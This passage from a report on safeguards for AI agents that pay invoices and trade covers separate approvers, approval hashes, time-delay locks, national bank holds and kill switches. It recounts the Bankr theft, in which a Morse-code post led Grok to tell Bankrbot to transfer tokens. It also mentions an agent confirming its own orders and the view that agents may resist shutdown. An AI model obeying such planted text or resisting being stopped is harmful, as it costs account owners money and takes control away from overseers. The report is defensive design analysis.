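| Approver | A thief has the first agent's credentials | The first agent misreads the amount | The invoice carries a fraudster's account number |
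|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent, asked again | No protection | Little protection | Little protection |
| A second copy of the model, with its own credentials | The thief still has to get past the copy | Some protection, but it may misread the same layout | Little protection |
| A different model, with its own credentials | The thief still has to get past the other model | Better protection, unless the models share the blind spot | Uncertain, as it reads the same forged invoice |
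| A program that compares the payment with the company's own records | The thief can pay only recorded invoices and accounts | Good protection if the purchase order is right | Good protection unless the fraudster has altered the supplier record too |

The simple program does best on the forged invoice because it has a separate source of evidence. But it cannot detect that the castings arrived cracked, while a second model that reads the company's email might.

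Podala Narasimha also recommends separating the agent that reads untrusted documents from the agent that plans actions. The reading agent cannot act, and the planning agent receives only the structured data that the reading agent extracts, never the raw documents. Text in an invoice such as "pay all outstanding bills today" therefore cannot reach the planning agent as an instruction. The altered castings invoice still gets through, because the fraudulent account number is data that the reading agent copies correctly.

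### A confirmation the agent gives itself

At the US broker tastytrade, an agent can confirm its own orders. It first submits an order as a dry run, which does not reach the market, and receives a token, a short code tied to that order. It then has 60 seconds to resend the order with the token. Wang and Saxena point out that this confirms only that two calls from one agent are consistent.

The check stops an order that has changed between the two calls, for instance through a software fault. But if planted text leads the agent to drop the protective put from a spread, the put will be missing from both calls and the token will match. tastytrade could turn the dry run into a real separation of duties by sending the token to the customer's phone and accepting it only from there, though customers would probably need more than 60 seconds.

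Whether a broker has a confirmation step is also a poor guide to how much a customer can lose. Alpaca's connection for agents has no confirmation step for option orders, according to Wang and Saxena, but its brokerage rejects uncovered options on every account. At tastytrade, which has a confirmation step, an agent can sell uncovered options if the account's permission level allows it. The Alpaca customer is therefore better protected against the unlimited loss that can come from selling an uncovered call.

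### The Bankr thefts

Two thefts in May 2026 involved Bankr, a service whose bot, Bankrbot, trades and transfers cryptocurrency in response to plain-language requests, including public posts on X. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot, and whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. One of these wallets belonged to the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot.

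On 4 May, someone took 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reconstructed the theft from posts on X, although the attacker's original message was no longer available. The wallet held a membership token that reportedly widened its transfer rights. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), the attacker had sent that token to the wallet. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code. Grok decoded it and replied in plain English, tagging Bankrbot and asking it to send the DRB tokens, which Bankrbot did.

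The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr's developer later said 80% of the funds had been returned.

Two agents took part in this transfer, but nobody approved it. Grok translated a message, and Bankrbot treated the translation as an order from the wallet's owner. The attacker's message therefore served as both the proposal and the approval.

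An earlier version of Bankr's bot guarded against this by ignoring all replies from Grok, but the latest rewrite lacked that block, according to a post by Bankr's developer that CryptoSlate reported. The original block may date from March 2025, when Bankr's developers cut off Grok's access after the chatbot had issued 17 tokens through the bot. The OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025) describes that episode. Bankr added a stronger block after the theft.

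Blocking Grok stops only one untrusted source, whereas a list of permitted recipients or a cap on the amount would have applied no matter who wrote the message. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* says that such a check depends on the payment, not on how someone persuaded the agent. CryptoSlate reported that Bankr offered recipient lists to account owners at the time. But neither Bankr's staff nor xAI's controlled Grok's wallet, so it is unclear who would have turned one on.

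The cause of the other theft is much less certain. On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 wallets. It halted all transactions and promised to repay the losses. The Merkle (2026) estimated the losses at $170,000 or more, while Bitcoinist (2026) reported $440,000 in three wallets linked to the attacker but no confirmed total. Yu Xian of the security firm SlowMist blamed the trust between Grok and Bankrbot, and both outlets repeated his explanation.

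There are good reasons to doubt this explanation. Yu Xian's post attributes it to a reply from Bankrbot itself, not to an investigation. The Merkle also describes a Morse-code message, which may be a detail from the 4 May theft. The earlier trick worked because Grok's account controlled the wallet that paid, but some of the 14 wallets belonged to other people, and a reply from Grok should not have counted as an instruction from them.

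Stolen keys would explain the theft at least as well as a misled bot. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, said there was no sign that anyone else had logged into his Bankr account, which Bitcoinist took to suggest that the attacker had obtained the private keys another way. Bankr told victims to set up new wallets with new recovery phrases on clean devices and to check their computers for malware. This advice fits stolen keys better than a misled bot, though it would be sensible after any theft.

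If one model accepted another's text as an order, a separate approver inside Bankr would have helped. But if the attacker had the keys, he could sign transfers without going through Bankrbot, and dividing work between agents would not have stopped him. Preventing that requires a wallet that needs signatures from two keys, each held by a different party.

### What a human approver catches

The AllPath deployment provides a rare count of one person's decisions about a trading agent. Zhang, who built and operated the system, reports three groups of requests.

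| Requests | Decided | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy changes the agent proposed overnight, 11–27 August | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Strategy changes proposed in chat, 28 August–2 October | 54 | 53 | 1 |
| Share orders, 10 August–28 September | 12 | 11 | 1 |

Three more chat proposals lapsed when newer ones replaced them. In total, Zhang approved 68 of 72 requests, or 94%.

The two overnight proposals that Zhang rejected had passed every automatic check. In both, share prices had risen too high for the agent's planned purchases, and the agent proposed buying near the current price. Zhang believed the rally in semiconductor shares was part of a cycle and preferred to wait for prices to fall. No size limit or format check could have blocked the proposals on the basis of that disagreement about the market.

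After 27 August, Zhang let the agent's overnight changes take effect without approval. The agent made 56 changes in five weeks, and the automatic checks rejected none. The changes included 19 new trading rules, 11 of which Zhang later removed, typically about eight days after the agent had added them. These removals suggest that much of the review still took place, only later, although Zhang may have been reorganising a strategy rather than removing bad rules. Late review is tolerable for a trading rule that has not yet done harm, but a $48,000 payment to a fraudster probably could not be recovered after eight days.

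The counts come from one person supervising his own software with no real money at stake, so they are a poor guide to how a busy payments clerk would behave. A high approval rate also doesn't show that the approver has stopped reading. Zhang may have accepted nearly all the changes proposed in chat because such changes often begin with something the operator wants. An agent that makes good proposals should also get many approvals.

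To find out whether its reviewers read the requests, a company can occasionally insert a false one, such as an invoice with the wrong account number, that the system will not pay even if someone approves it. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of the errors in requests she reads but approves half of all requests unread. She misses all the errors in the unread half and 10% of those in the other half, or 55% overall. If the agent gets 1% of payments wrong, 0.55% of payments would go out wrong, nearly as bad as with the checker with the shared blind spots.

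Careful reviewers can also fail if the screen shows them wrong information. For several days, none of AllPath's four live strategies was active, so their stop-losses would not have triggered, yet every page displayed them as normal. Zhang found the problem by checking manually. Another time, the system displayed the time an order was submitted as the time it was traded, and the operator misunderstood the position for 17 hours.

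Wang and Saxena note that an approver cannot check a claim about an option's volatility against a price chart, because the figure comes from a pricing model, and the agent itself usually gets it ready-made from another tool.

The approval screen should therefore get its facts from a source other than the agent. AllPath's screens show the price that triggered an order, the current price, the difference between them and whether the market is open. For the castings invoice, the manager would need to see the account number in the supplier record, the date it last changed and the amounts of recent payments. With these on the screen, the manager could easily notice a change of account three days before a $48,000 payment.

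### Tying an approval to one payment

If the manager clicks "approve" on a request called "castings invoice", the agent could still change the account number before the payment goes out. The approval has to cover the exact payment. Podala Narasimha does this with a hash, a short code computed from a piece of data. If any character of the data changes, the hash changes too.

For the castings invoice, the process could work as follows:

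1. A program outside the agent fixes the payee, account number, amount, currency, date and invoice number, and computes a hash of them.
2. The manager sees those same fields and approves them on her own device, which signs the hash together with an expiry time.
3. The payment program computes the hash again from the payment it is about to send. It refuses to pay if the hash differs, the signature is invalid, the time has passed or someone has already used the approval.
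4. The program marks the approval as used in the same step in which it claims the payment for sending, so that two simultaneous requests cannot both succeed.

The last step protects approvals in the same way that reserving the amount protects budgets. A fault in AllPath's code could have executed an order twice, but the code review found it before it reached the live system. AllPath's approval links work only once, even if the action they trigger then fails. A failed payment therefore needs a fresh approval, which is a nuisance but prevents a retry from paying twice.

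An approval can also become wrong even if the request hasn't changed. AllPath's reviewer found a case where an old proposal was still waiting after the operator had approved a newer one that tightened a stop-loss. Approving the old one would have silently undone the change. AllPath now compares the current strategy file with the version the agent based its proposal on, and rejects the proposal if they differ by even one byte. The manufacturer could get the same protection by including the supplier record's version number in the hash, so any change to the bank details cancels approvals already given.

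The right expiry time depends on the transaction. AllPath's links expire after 24 hours. Zhang's six decisions on overnight proposals took a median of 8.8 hours, but the slowest took 80.7 hours because it ran over a weekend. A link sent on Friday evening would have expired long before then, so the operator would have had to approve through the website. Approval of the invoice could reasonably last until the due date. Approval of a share order at a fixed price might need to expire within minutes, because an approval given at $50 means little once the price is $43.

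None of this improves the manager's judgement. If she approves a payment to a fraudster's account, the hash will match and the payment will go out.

### Human review at machine speed

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* for consultation, with comments due by 22 July. The FSB describes the report's contents as a menu of options, not an international standard.

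It lists three controls for agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' money. One or two people should approve transactions above a certain value. Agents should have no direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment. The firm should keep records of what the agents did.

A company that handles too many payments for people to review can require approval for only the largest, where a mistake costs most. The payment company in the earlier example handles 10,000 payments a day. At five minutes per review, reviewing all of them would take 833 hours a day, the work of about 100 people. If only the largest 2% need approval, and each needs two people, the reviews take about 33 hours a day, or four to five full-time staff, which is expensive but possible. Requiring a person to carry out every payment by hand would bring back most of the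 work that the agent was supposed to remove.

In trading, delay is a bigger obstacle to separate approval than staffing, because the price can move while an order waits for a reviewer. In AllPath, changes that had waited a median of 8.8 hours for approval took effect within about two minutes once Zhang stopped reviewing them.

The FSB recommends that people approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed. For highly autonomous systems, it describes a role in which people decide how much freedom the system has and set its limits. AllPath treats stop-losses this way. The operator can authorise a rule to sell if the price falls below $170, and a program then applies it without further approval. The operator has time to review the rule and doesn't have to rush through many separate orders. This works for orders that someone can describe in advance, but an agent that devises new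 trades each day still needs a reviewer or tight limits.

The FSB also accepts that machines may have to do much of the monitoring, while the firm and its staff remain accountable. Automated monitoring saves time, but a language model that reads the same documents as the agent may miss the same problems.

The FSB suggests that firms detect careless review by investigating staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes. Zhang's 53 approvals out of 54 chat proposals would trigger such an investigation, though the explanation might well be innocent. A firm would have better evidence if it also inserted false requests and checked whether staff approved them.

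## Delaying a transaction so that it can be cancelled

A time-delay lock holds an authorised payment for a set period and then releases it unless somebody cancels it, whereas an approval requirement holds a payment until somebody agrees to it. The lock gives the manufacturer a second chance after a careless approval, and staff don't have to act on every payment. But it protects the manufacturer only if someone looks at the waiting payment, recognises that it is wrong and cancels it in time.

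### How much protection a delay gives

A simple formula combines these conditions:

P(stopped) = w × c × (1 − e^(−T/m))

P(stopped) is the chance that the delay stops a bad payment, w is the chance that anyone looks at the payment, and c is the chance that cancelling works. T is the length of the delay, and m is the mean time to discovery, which is how long someone who is looking takes on average to notice the error. The constant e is about 2.718. The last factor is the chance that someone who is looking notices the error before the delay ends, assuming that an error nobody has noticed yet is equally likely to be noticed in any hour.

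Suppose that m is 6 hours, w is 0.7 and c is 0.95. These are invented numbers, as are the results in the table.

| Delay | Chance of discovery in time, if someone looks | Chance of stopping the payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15% | 10% |
| 6 hours | 63% | 42% |
| 24 hours | 98% | 65% |
| 48 hours | Over 99.9% | 66% |

Extending the delay from 24 to 48 hours adds only about one percentage point, because nearly everyone who will notice does so within the first 24 hours. No delay can raise the result above w × c, which is 66.5% here. Raising w from 0.7 to 0.9, perhaps by making a named person responsible for looking, would raise the 24-hour result to 84%. A clearer alert that cuts m to one hour would make a one-hour delay as effective as a six-hour delay is now.

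The mean time to discovery also depends on the kind of error. Someone who knows the supplier may spot an extra zero when they read the notice. The forged castings invoice has the right amount and date, so the company might not discover the fraud until the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid. If that takes three weeks on average, a 24-hour delay stops the payment about 3% of the time. The delay works much better if it also triggers a check, such as a phone call to the supplier.

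The assumption that discovery is equally likely in any hour does not hold at night or at weekends. A 24-hour lock that starts at 6 p.m. on Friday ends before anyone is back at work. The manufacturer can avoid this by counting only working hours, or by releasing payments only when someone is on duty.

### Which transactions should wait, and for how long

If the manufacturer delayed every payment and sent a notice for each, staff would soon stop reading the notices and w would fall. The best transactions to delay are first payments to a new payee, changes to a payee's bank details and increases in a limit. A thief usually needs at least one of these, and a company makes few of them on an ordinary day.

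Banks already treat changes such as a new device or payee as risky. *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), by the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, describes a minimum wait of 12 hours in Singapore after a customer activates digital banking on a new device, resets important credentials or starts a first transfer to a new payee. During that time, banks may suspend or limit payments from the account.

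The RBI has since drafted something similar for India. According to *RBI looks to arm customers with a 'stop switch' for digital payments* (Panda, 2026), banks would cap total transfers through a newly activated payment channel for the first 24 hours, and the customer could not change the cap during that time. Otherwise, a thief could raise the cap at once and would not be slowed by it.

Changes that reduce risk should take effect immediately. If the treasurer lowers the agent's daily limit because something looks wrong, a 24-hour wait would let the agent keep moving money under the old limit for another day.

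The right length for a delay depends on how soon someone can realistically check the payment and how much the wait costs. Delaying an invoice payment may cost nothing. If the agent authorises the castings payment on Tuesday to go out on Friday, the company has three days to cancel it and still pays on time. If the company starts a 24-hour delay on Friday, it pays late and owes the $960 fee from the earlier example. With a 65% chance of stopping a bad payment, that delay would be worth the fee only if more than about 3% of such payments were fraudulent (960 divided by 65% of 48,000).

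### Who hears about the delay and who can end it

The notice has to reach a person by a route the agent does not control. An agent that sorts its owner's email could file the notice away before she reads it. The RBI's draft includes a useful precaution for the "trusted person" whom a customer chooses to approve large transfers. Panda reports that banks would have to make sure this person's mobile number differs from the one linked to the customer's account. Someone who has taken over the customer's phone could not then also approve transfers as the trusted person.

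Several people should each be able to cancel a payment without anyone else's approval, because a mistaken cancellation usually costs far less than a payment to a fraudster. The agent can also be allowed to cancel payments, in case it notices its own mistake. A manipulated agent might cancel genuine payments to delay them, but it could already do that by not proposing them. After a person cancels a payment, the program should reject any new attempt by the agent to pay the same invoice.

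Whether a delayed payment can be cancelled depends on how it reached the bank. A payment initiation firm sends orders to a customer's bank on the customer's behalf, much as an agent might. If the bank delays one of these payments, the initiation firm cannot cancel it and may wait up to four days to learn the outcome. *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK payment firms, reports that firms raised this problem. The FCA replied that it had no power to change the rules on cancellation.

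Firms also warned the FCA that a shop might mistake a delayed payment for a cancelled one and withhold the goods, then receive the money days later. An agent could make this worse by paying the shop again from another account, so the agent needs to receive a clear "delayed" status.

Some genuine payments are urgent, so someone must be able to shorten the wait. The RBI's paper proposed letting payers exempt a single transaction or a trusted payee, which it calls whitelisting. It acknowledged that fraudsters might persuade their victims to use the exemption. An attacker could also plant text that leads an agent to use it, so agents should not be able to exempt any transaction or payee. Adding a payee to the exempt list should also involve a delay.

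A similar problem arises if the bank asks the payer to reconfirm. Under the RBI's original proposal, a bank that found a transfer suspicious would explain why, and would send the money if the payer still wanted to go ahead. The explanation could lead a person whom a fraudster has rushed into paying to reconsider. But if the agent answers the bank's message, it confirms its own payment, as agents can at tastytrade.

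### When money or details change during the wait

The program has to reserve the money, as it does for a budget, or the agent may spend the $48,000 on other invoices before Friday. Under the RBI's proposal, the bank would provisionally debit the account when the wait began. The FCA thinks that the money should stay in the payer's account and earn interest, but that the payer should be unable to spend it.

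If the final check before release finds that the supplier's bank details have changed, the program should restart the wait, because whoever reviewed the payment the first time saw the old account details. If the invoice is in a foreign currency, the company also needs a rule for changes in the exchange rate during the wait. For example, the program might release the payment if the cost in dollars has risen by less than 1%, and otherwise ask the finance manager.

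### Why trades are harder to delay

Suppose the broker waits 24 hours before placing the customer's order for 40 shares at $50 or less. If the price rises to $53, the order doesn't execute and she misses the gain. If the price falls to $43, the order executes, but the price may have fallen because bad news came out overnight. The delay therefore tends to prevent purchases that would have done well at first and allow ones that would have done badly. Delaying a sale in a falling market can be even worse.

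There is also less to gain from delaying a trade than from delaying a payment. If the customer's agent buys $2,000 of the wrong shares and she sells them after a 2% fall, she loses $40 plus trading costs. If the agent sends $2,000 to a fraudster, she may lose all of it. A mistaken trade can lose more when the shares are hard to sell, or when it involves options whose losses can exceed the amount of the order.

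A broker can get much of the benefit of a delay by applying it to withdrawals, newly linked bank accounts and requests for permission to sell uncovered options, since these can let money leave the account or expose it to a new kind of risk. The agent can still trade at normal speed. Limits that a program checks before sending each order are more suitable for trades.

Even a delay on payments can affect trading. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025) advises customers to plan ahead when they transfer money to buy shares, because a hold on the transfer could lead to fees.

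### Bank holds in Singapore, the UK and India

Since 15 October 2025, Singapore's seven largest retail banks have applied a fixed threshold to current and savings accounts holding at least S$50,000. If a digital transaction, together with withdrawals in the past 24 hours, would take more than half of the balance, the bank holds it for 24 hours or rejects it. The bank does the same with every later transaction out of the account. It notifies the customer immediately through its app or website. If the customer does nothing, a held payment goes through after 24 hours.

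Suppose a customer has S$100,000 and her agent pays S$30,000 in the morning and S$25,000 in the afternoon. The two payments together exceed half the balance, so the bank holds the second. It may then also hold a S$200 payment to a plumber. But a single S$45,000 payment by the agent to a fraudster would not trigger this rule, although the bank's other fraud checks might stop it.

The banks exempt recurring payments and bills owed to organisations they recognise. A customer with an urgent payment can verify it at a branch, at a cash machine or by phone, depending on the bank. OCBC's *Shared Responsibility Framework* page says that customers cannot opt out. Fintech News Singapore reports that the hold even covers transfers to a customer's own account at another institution, because the sending bank cannot verify who owns that account.

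A UK bank must normally deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) lets the bank choose to take until the end of the fourth business day, but only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. For an order received on Monday, the bank must establish those grounds by the end of Tuesday and can then hold the payment until the end of Friday.

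The bank can use this time only to contact the payer or another relevant party and decide whether to pay. According to the FCA, the bank must send the money as soon as it has established that it should, even if the four days are not over. It must tell the payer about the delay and the reasons for it, and pay any interest or charges the delay causes. This covers a supplier's late fee, but not the profit on an investment the payer missed.

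These conditions exclude many of the errors an agent might make. If the manufacturer were a UK company and its agent added a zero to an invoice by mistake, the bank could not use this power because nobody would have acted dishonestly. The bank could use it for a forged invoice, but only if it found reasonable grounds for suspicion. The FCA says that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious, and an agent may well make payments that look unusual for that customer.

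Larger companies can also agree with their bank that the power will not apply to their payments. A company that lets an agent pay suppliers has good reason to refuse this. It still needs its own time-delay lock before the order boundary, because the bank's power doesn't cover honest mistakes.

India considered a shorter delay for a much wider set of payments. In an April 2026 paper, the RBI suggested a one-hour wait for transfers of ₹10,000 or more by individuals and small firms, during which the payer could cancel for any reason. The rule would have exempted payments to merchants and recurring payments. Transfers above ₹10,000 made up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money involved.

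Industry sources in Kawale's *RBI's lagged credit proposal may raise costs, need switch changes* (2026) said that the one-hour wait would add load to the system that routes payments between banks, and that banks would bear the cost. Panda and Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) both report that the RBI's draft rules of 23 November 2026 leave out the wait.

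The draft keeps the trusted person, whose approval customers can choose to require for transfers above an amount they set. If the trusted person doesn't answer within an hour, the bank rejects the transfer. Under the abandoned proposal, the bank would have sent the money if the payer did nothing for an hour.

That difference matters a lot when people respond slowly. Suppose a trusted person takes an average of 6 hours to look at a request, the same invented figure as before. Only 15% of answers would arrive within the hour, so the bank would reject 85% of genuine transfers. A customer would probably phone the trusted person first, but an agent that makes transfers at 3 a.m. might not.

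The trusted person would see few of India's digital payments because the draft excludes merchant payments and those made through the Unified Payments Interface, which Kawale says carries more than 85% of digital payments by number. The public can comment until 14 December, and banks would have until 1 July 2027 to offer the new tools, according to Mint's *RBI proposes greater customer control for fraud prevention* (2026).

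| | Singapore | UK | India, April 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the wait | More than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 leaving within 24 hours | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer | Any covered transfer of ₹10,000 or more |
| Longest wait | 24 hours | End of the fourth business day after the order | 1 hour |
| If the payer does nothing | The bank releases a held payment | The bank decides | The bank sends the payment |
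| Way to avoid or shorten it | Verify the payment with the bank | Larger companies can agree an opt-out | Exempt the transaction or payee |
| Position in November 2026 | In force | In force | Left out of the draft rules |

Singapore's fixed threshold is the easiest of these for a company to copy, because a program can apply it without judging whether a payment is suspicious. The manufacturer could hold any payment that brings its agent's total payments for the day above half the balance of the agent's account. It would still need a separate rule for new payees, since a fraudulent invoice may be for well under half the balance.

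### Whether bank delays have reduced losses

No published figure appears to isolate how Singapore's hold has affected fraud. The Association of Banks in Singapore says that security measures averted S$78 million of scam losses in the first seven months of 2025, but this figure covers all the large banks' measures and predates the hold, which began in October. Customers' letters to *The Straits Times* complaining about delayed transfers are some evidence of inconvenience, but they don't show how many genuine payments the banks held.

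The available UK figures for the delay power are forecasts, which the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) reviewed before the power took effect. The RPC checks the government's estimates of what new rules will cost. Its review, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), reports that 0.04% to 0.24% of payments were expected to raise a possible fraud alert, with a best estimate equivalent to 0.12%. At that rate, the invented payment company with 10,000 payments a day would have 12 alerts a day to investigate.

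The government estimated the net benefit at £87.7 million, nearly all of it money that banks would no longer have to refund to fraud victims. An earlier version of the forecast contained a spreadsheet error that greatly overstated the number of alerts. The RPC accepted the corrected version but rated the plan for measuring results as weak.

UK fraud figures since then do not settle the question. The delay power concerns authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports independent research that found that these losses over Faster Payments, the UK's instant payment system, fell by around 21%. But the research measured the change after banks had to start reimbursing victims on 7 October 2024. The delay power began on 30 October, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the two measures. Banks that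 have to refund victims also have a stronger reason to improve their other fraud checks.

The trade body UK Finance counted a 19% rise in the same kind of fraud in 2025. It attributes the difference to how each side collected its data. The consultancy Frontier Economics, which carried out the independent research, dated each fraud by when the victim paid, whereas the usual industry count uses the date the bank closed the claim, so a fraud from September 2024 might appear in the 2025 total. Frontier's method is better for judging a rule that began on a particular date. The FCA and the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) also report that claims fell by around 15% in the first nine months of mandatory reimbursement, which is consistent with a decline but does not isolate the effect of delays.

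Banks should have the records needed to count the genuine payments they delay, because the FCA expects them to note the length of each delay, the reason for it and whether they eventually made the payment. Some firms asked the FCA to collect figures on how many delayed payments were fraudulent and how many were genuine. The FCA said it would first gather data through its normal supervision and consult later on permanent monitoring. No one seems to have published a count of delayed genuine payments since.

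A company can test how well its own delay works more directly, using the same kind of false requests that test whether reviewers read what they approve. If staff cancel 14 out of 20 before the delay ends, the company can roughly estimate how often they look and recognise the error in time. The test should include both extra zeros and forged bank details, which are harder to spot.

### Delays written into blockchain programs

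Some cryptocurrency services build a timelock into the program that controls their money. The program is stored on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions kept by many computers, and it holds funds and moves them according to fixed rules. The timelock keeps an approved action in a queue until a set time has passed. The queue is usually public, so anyone can inspect the action during the wait.

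Making a pending action public doesn't ensure that anyone will understand it or be able to stop it. Suppose that a lending service has a two-day timelock and an attacker gets approval for an update with a hidden instruction to send him the deposits. Dozens of people may read the update's title without anyone reading its code. Even if someone finds the instruction, the program may not let anyone cancel an approved action. In the formula, w or c would then be close to zero, and a four-day delay would be little better than a two-day one. Customers might still have time to withdraw their money, but a company waiting on an outgoing payment doesn't have that protection.

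A timelock can also prolong a loss. If the same service's developers find a fault that overpays customers by $20,000 an hour and write a correction within an hour, a 48-hour wait before it takes effect would cost another $960,000. Some services therefore have a separate emergency power to pause the program, so that they can stop the loss while they check the correction.

If the people who approve updates can set the delay to zero immediately, a thief with their keys can do the same and then take the money in the next transaction. The program can prevent this by applying the existing delay to any change in the delay, so that reducing it from two days to zero takes two days.

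The same rule suits an agent that pays invoices. If the manufacturer has a 24-hour lock on new payees, a change that reduces the lock to one hour should also take 24 hours to take effect.

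## Stopping an agent that is already running

A time-delay lock lets staff cancel a waiting payment, but a faulty agent may keep sending more. Closing the agent's program doesn't cancel instructions it has already sent. Suppose that on Wednesday the manufacturer's agent starts paying old invoices a second time, sending some payments at once and scheduling twelve more for Friday. A clerk notices and closes the program, but the bank still sends the twelve duplicates on Friday because it already holds the instructions. Similarly, if the broker's customer closes her agent, its order for 40 shares stays at the trading venue until it trades, expires or is cancelled.

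Closing the program may not stop the agent. Some servers automatically restart a program that shuts down, and a second copy may be running elsewhere. Denton, who works in the Bank of England's payments operations division but was writing in a personal capacity, points out in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* that modern AI systems run across many cloud services, often with no single physical off-switch. Denton also thinks agents may resist being shut down.

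The kill switch should act on the payment program, the bank or the broker, and the agent should have no access to the switch. A message telling the agent to stop is no more reliable than a spending limit written in its instructions. But if the payment program rejects the agent's requests, no money leaves through that program, whatever the agent does. The manufacturer therefore doesn't have to know whether its own agent would resist being stopped.

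### The steps in order

1. Detect the fault, through an automatic alert or a person who notices something wrong.
2. Decide to stop. Someone with the authority to do this alone should be on duty whenever the agent can move money.
3. Refuse all new instructions from the agent at the order boundary.
4. Revoke the agent's passwords and keys, and end any session that is already open.
5. Cancel the agent's scheduled payments and its resting orders, which are orders waiting at a venue to trade.
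6. Trace in-flight transactions, and ask the bank or broker which ones it can still stop.
7. Decide what to do with open positions, such as shares the agent has bought and still holds.
8. Preserve the records.
9. Restart the agent only when a person decides to.

The payment program should refuse new instructions from the agent before staff cancel its existing orders, because a running agent may find that its orders have disappeared and place them again. Refusing instructions should also come before revoking the agent's credentials, because the program can do it at once, while staff may need time to find every key the agent holds. Staff still have to find every key, since one might work directly with the bank and bypass the payment program. They also need their own credentials for cancelling orders, because if only the agent's key can cancel them, nobody can do so once that key is revoked.

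Once the agent can't transact, staff don't need to shut down its program immediately. Some evidence, such as the documents the model was working from, may exist only in the program's memory. Before shutting the program down, staff should suspend it and copy this evidence, along with the agent's tool calls, the model version and the limits in force at the time.

Restarting too early can repeat the damage. If its invoice list is out of date, the agent may pay bills again when the first payment is already on its way. Staff should first compare the list with the bank's records, then run the agent with low limits for a few days.

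### What each minute costs

A company can estimate how much it stands to lose before a stop works:

Exposure = loss rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect) + in-flight amount

The loss rate covers payments that become final while the agent is still running. The in-flight amount covers payments the agent sent before the stop that will become final afterward because nobody can recall them.

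Suppose an agent is sending $6,000 a minute to a fraudster by instant payment. Staff take 20 minutes to notice, 10 minutes to reach a manager who can authorise a stop, and 5 minutes to block the agent. Another $12,000 is in a batch that the bank cannot pull back. The company's exposure is $6,000 × 35 + $12,000, or $222,000. The table shows what the same invented company would gain from a faster stop.

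| Arrangement | Minutes until the stop works | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 35 | $222,000 |
| The clerk on duty may stop the agent alone, and decides in 1 minute | 26 | $168,000 |
| A circuit breaker trips after 1 minute, but blocking the agent takes 5 more | 6 | $48,000 |
| A circuit breaker trips after 1 minute and blocks the agent at once | 1 | $18,000 |

Letting the clerk decide costs nothing and saves $54,000. In the last row, the batch makes up two-thirds of the exposure, and a faster stop would not reduce that part.

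The formula works less well for trading because the loss rate changes with the market. After the stop, the company still holds whatever the agent bought, so the estimate should also include the cost of selling it.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US broker, had one of the best-documented failures to stop trading software. The software followed fixed rules and used no AI. On 1 August 2012, according to the SEC (2013), Knight's order router sent more than 4 million orders into the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

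The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the fault to an update that a technician copied to only seven of the router's eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the setting switched Power Peg on again. The function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. It kept sending them because in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and had not retested the rest.

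Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, though the final loss depended on the prices at which it got out of its unwanted positions. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. At that average rate, stopping the router after five minutes would have meant a loss of $51 million. The real figure would probably have been lower, since a smaller position is easier to close without moving the price.

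Knight could have detected the fault before it lost any money. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not read such messages, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Knight then spent much of the 45 minutes finding the cause while the router was still running. It had no written procedure for such an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team tried to repair the router in the live market. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still held the old code, so incoming orders activated Power Peg there too.

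Blocking orders before they left Knight would not have required anyone to know what was causing them. The SEC's findings show why none of Knight's several controls did this.

| What Knight had | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks on orders before they reached the router | The fault was inside the router |
| A limit on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened for the opening auction, as the 212 did |
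| A $2 million position limit on the account that received the shares | Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order |
| A screen that showed positions after each trade | It gave no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind in heavy trading |
| An automatic shutdown when losses reached a limit | It covered only certain strategies of one trading group |

The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. If the $2 million limit had been a hard block, it would have tripped almost immediately. Knight also lacked a program to compare the orders entering the router with those leaving it. Such a program would have found 212 orders entering and millions leaving. The manufacturer can make the same comparison between the invoices that staff have approved and the payments its agent sends.

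Without admitting or denying the findings, Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges under Rule 15c3-5, the rule on checks before a trade. The SEC also criticised how the firm had handled an earlier mistake in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send orders by mistake.

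### The kill switch in EU trading rules

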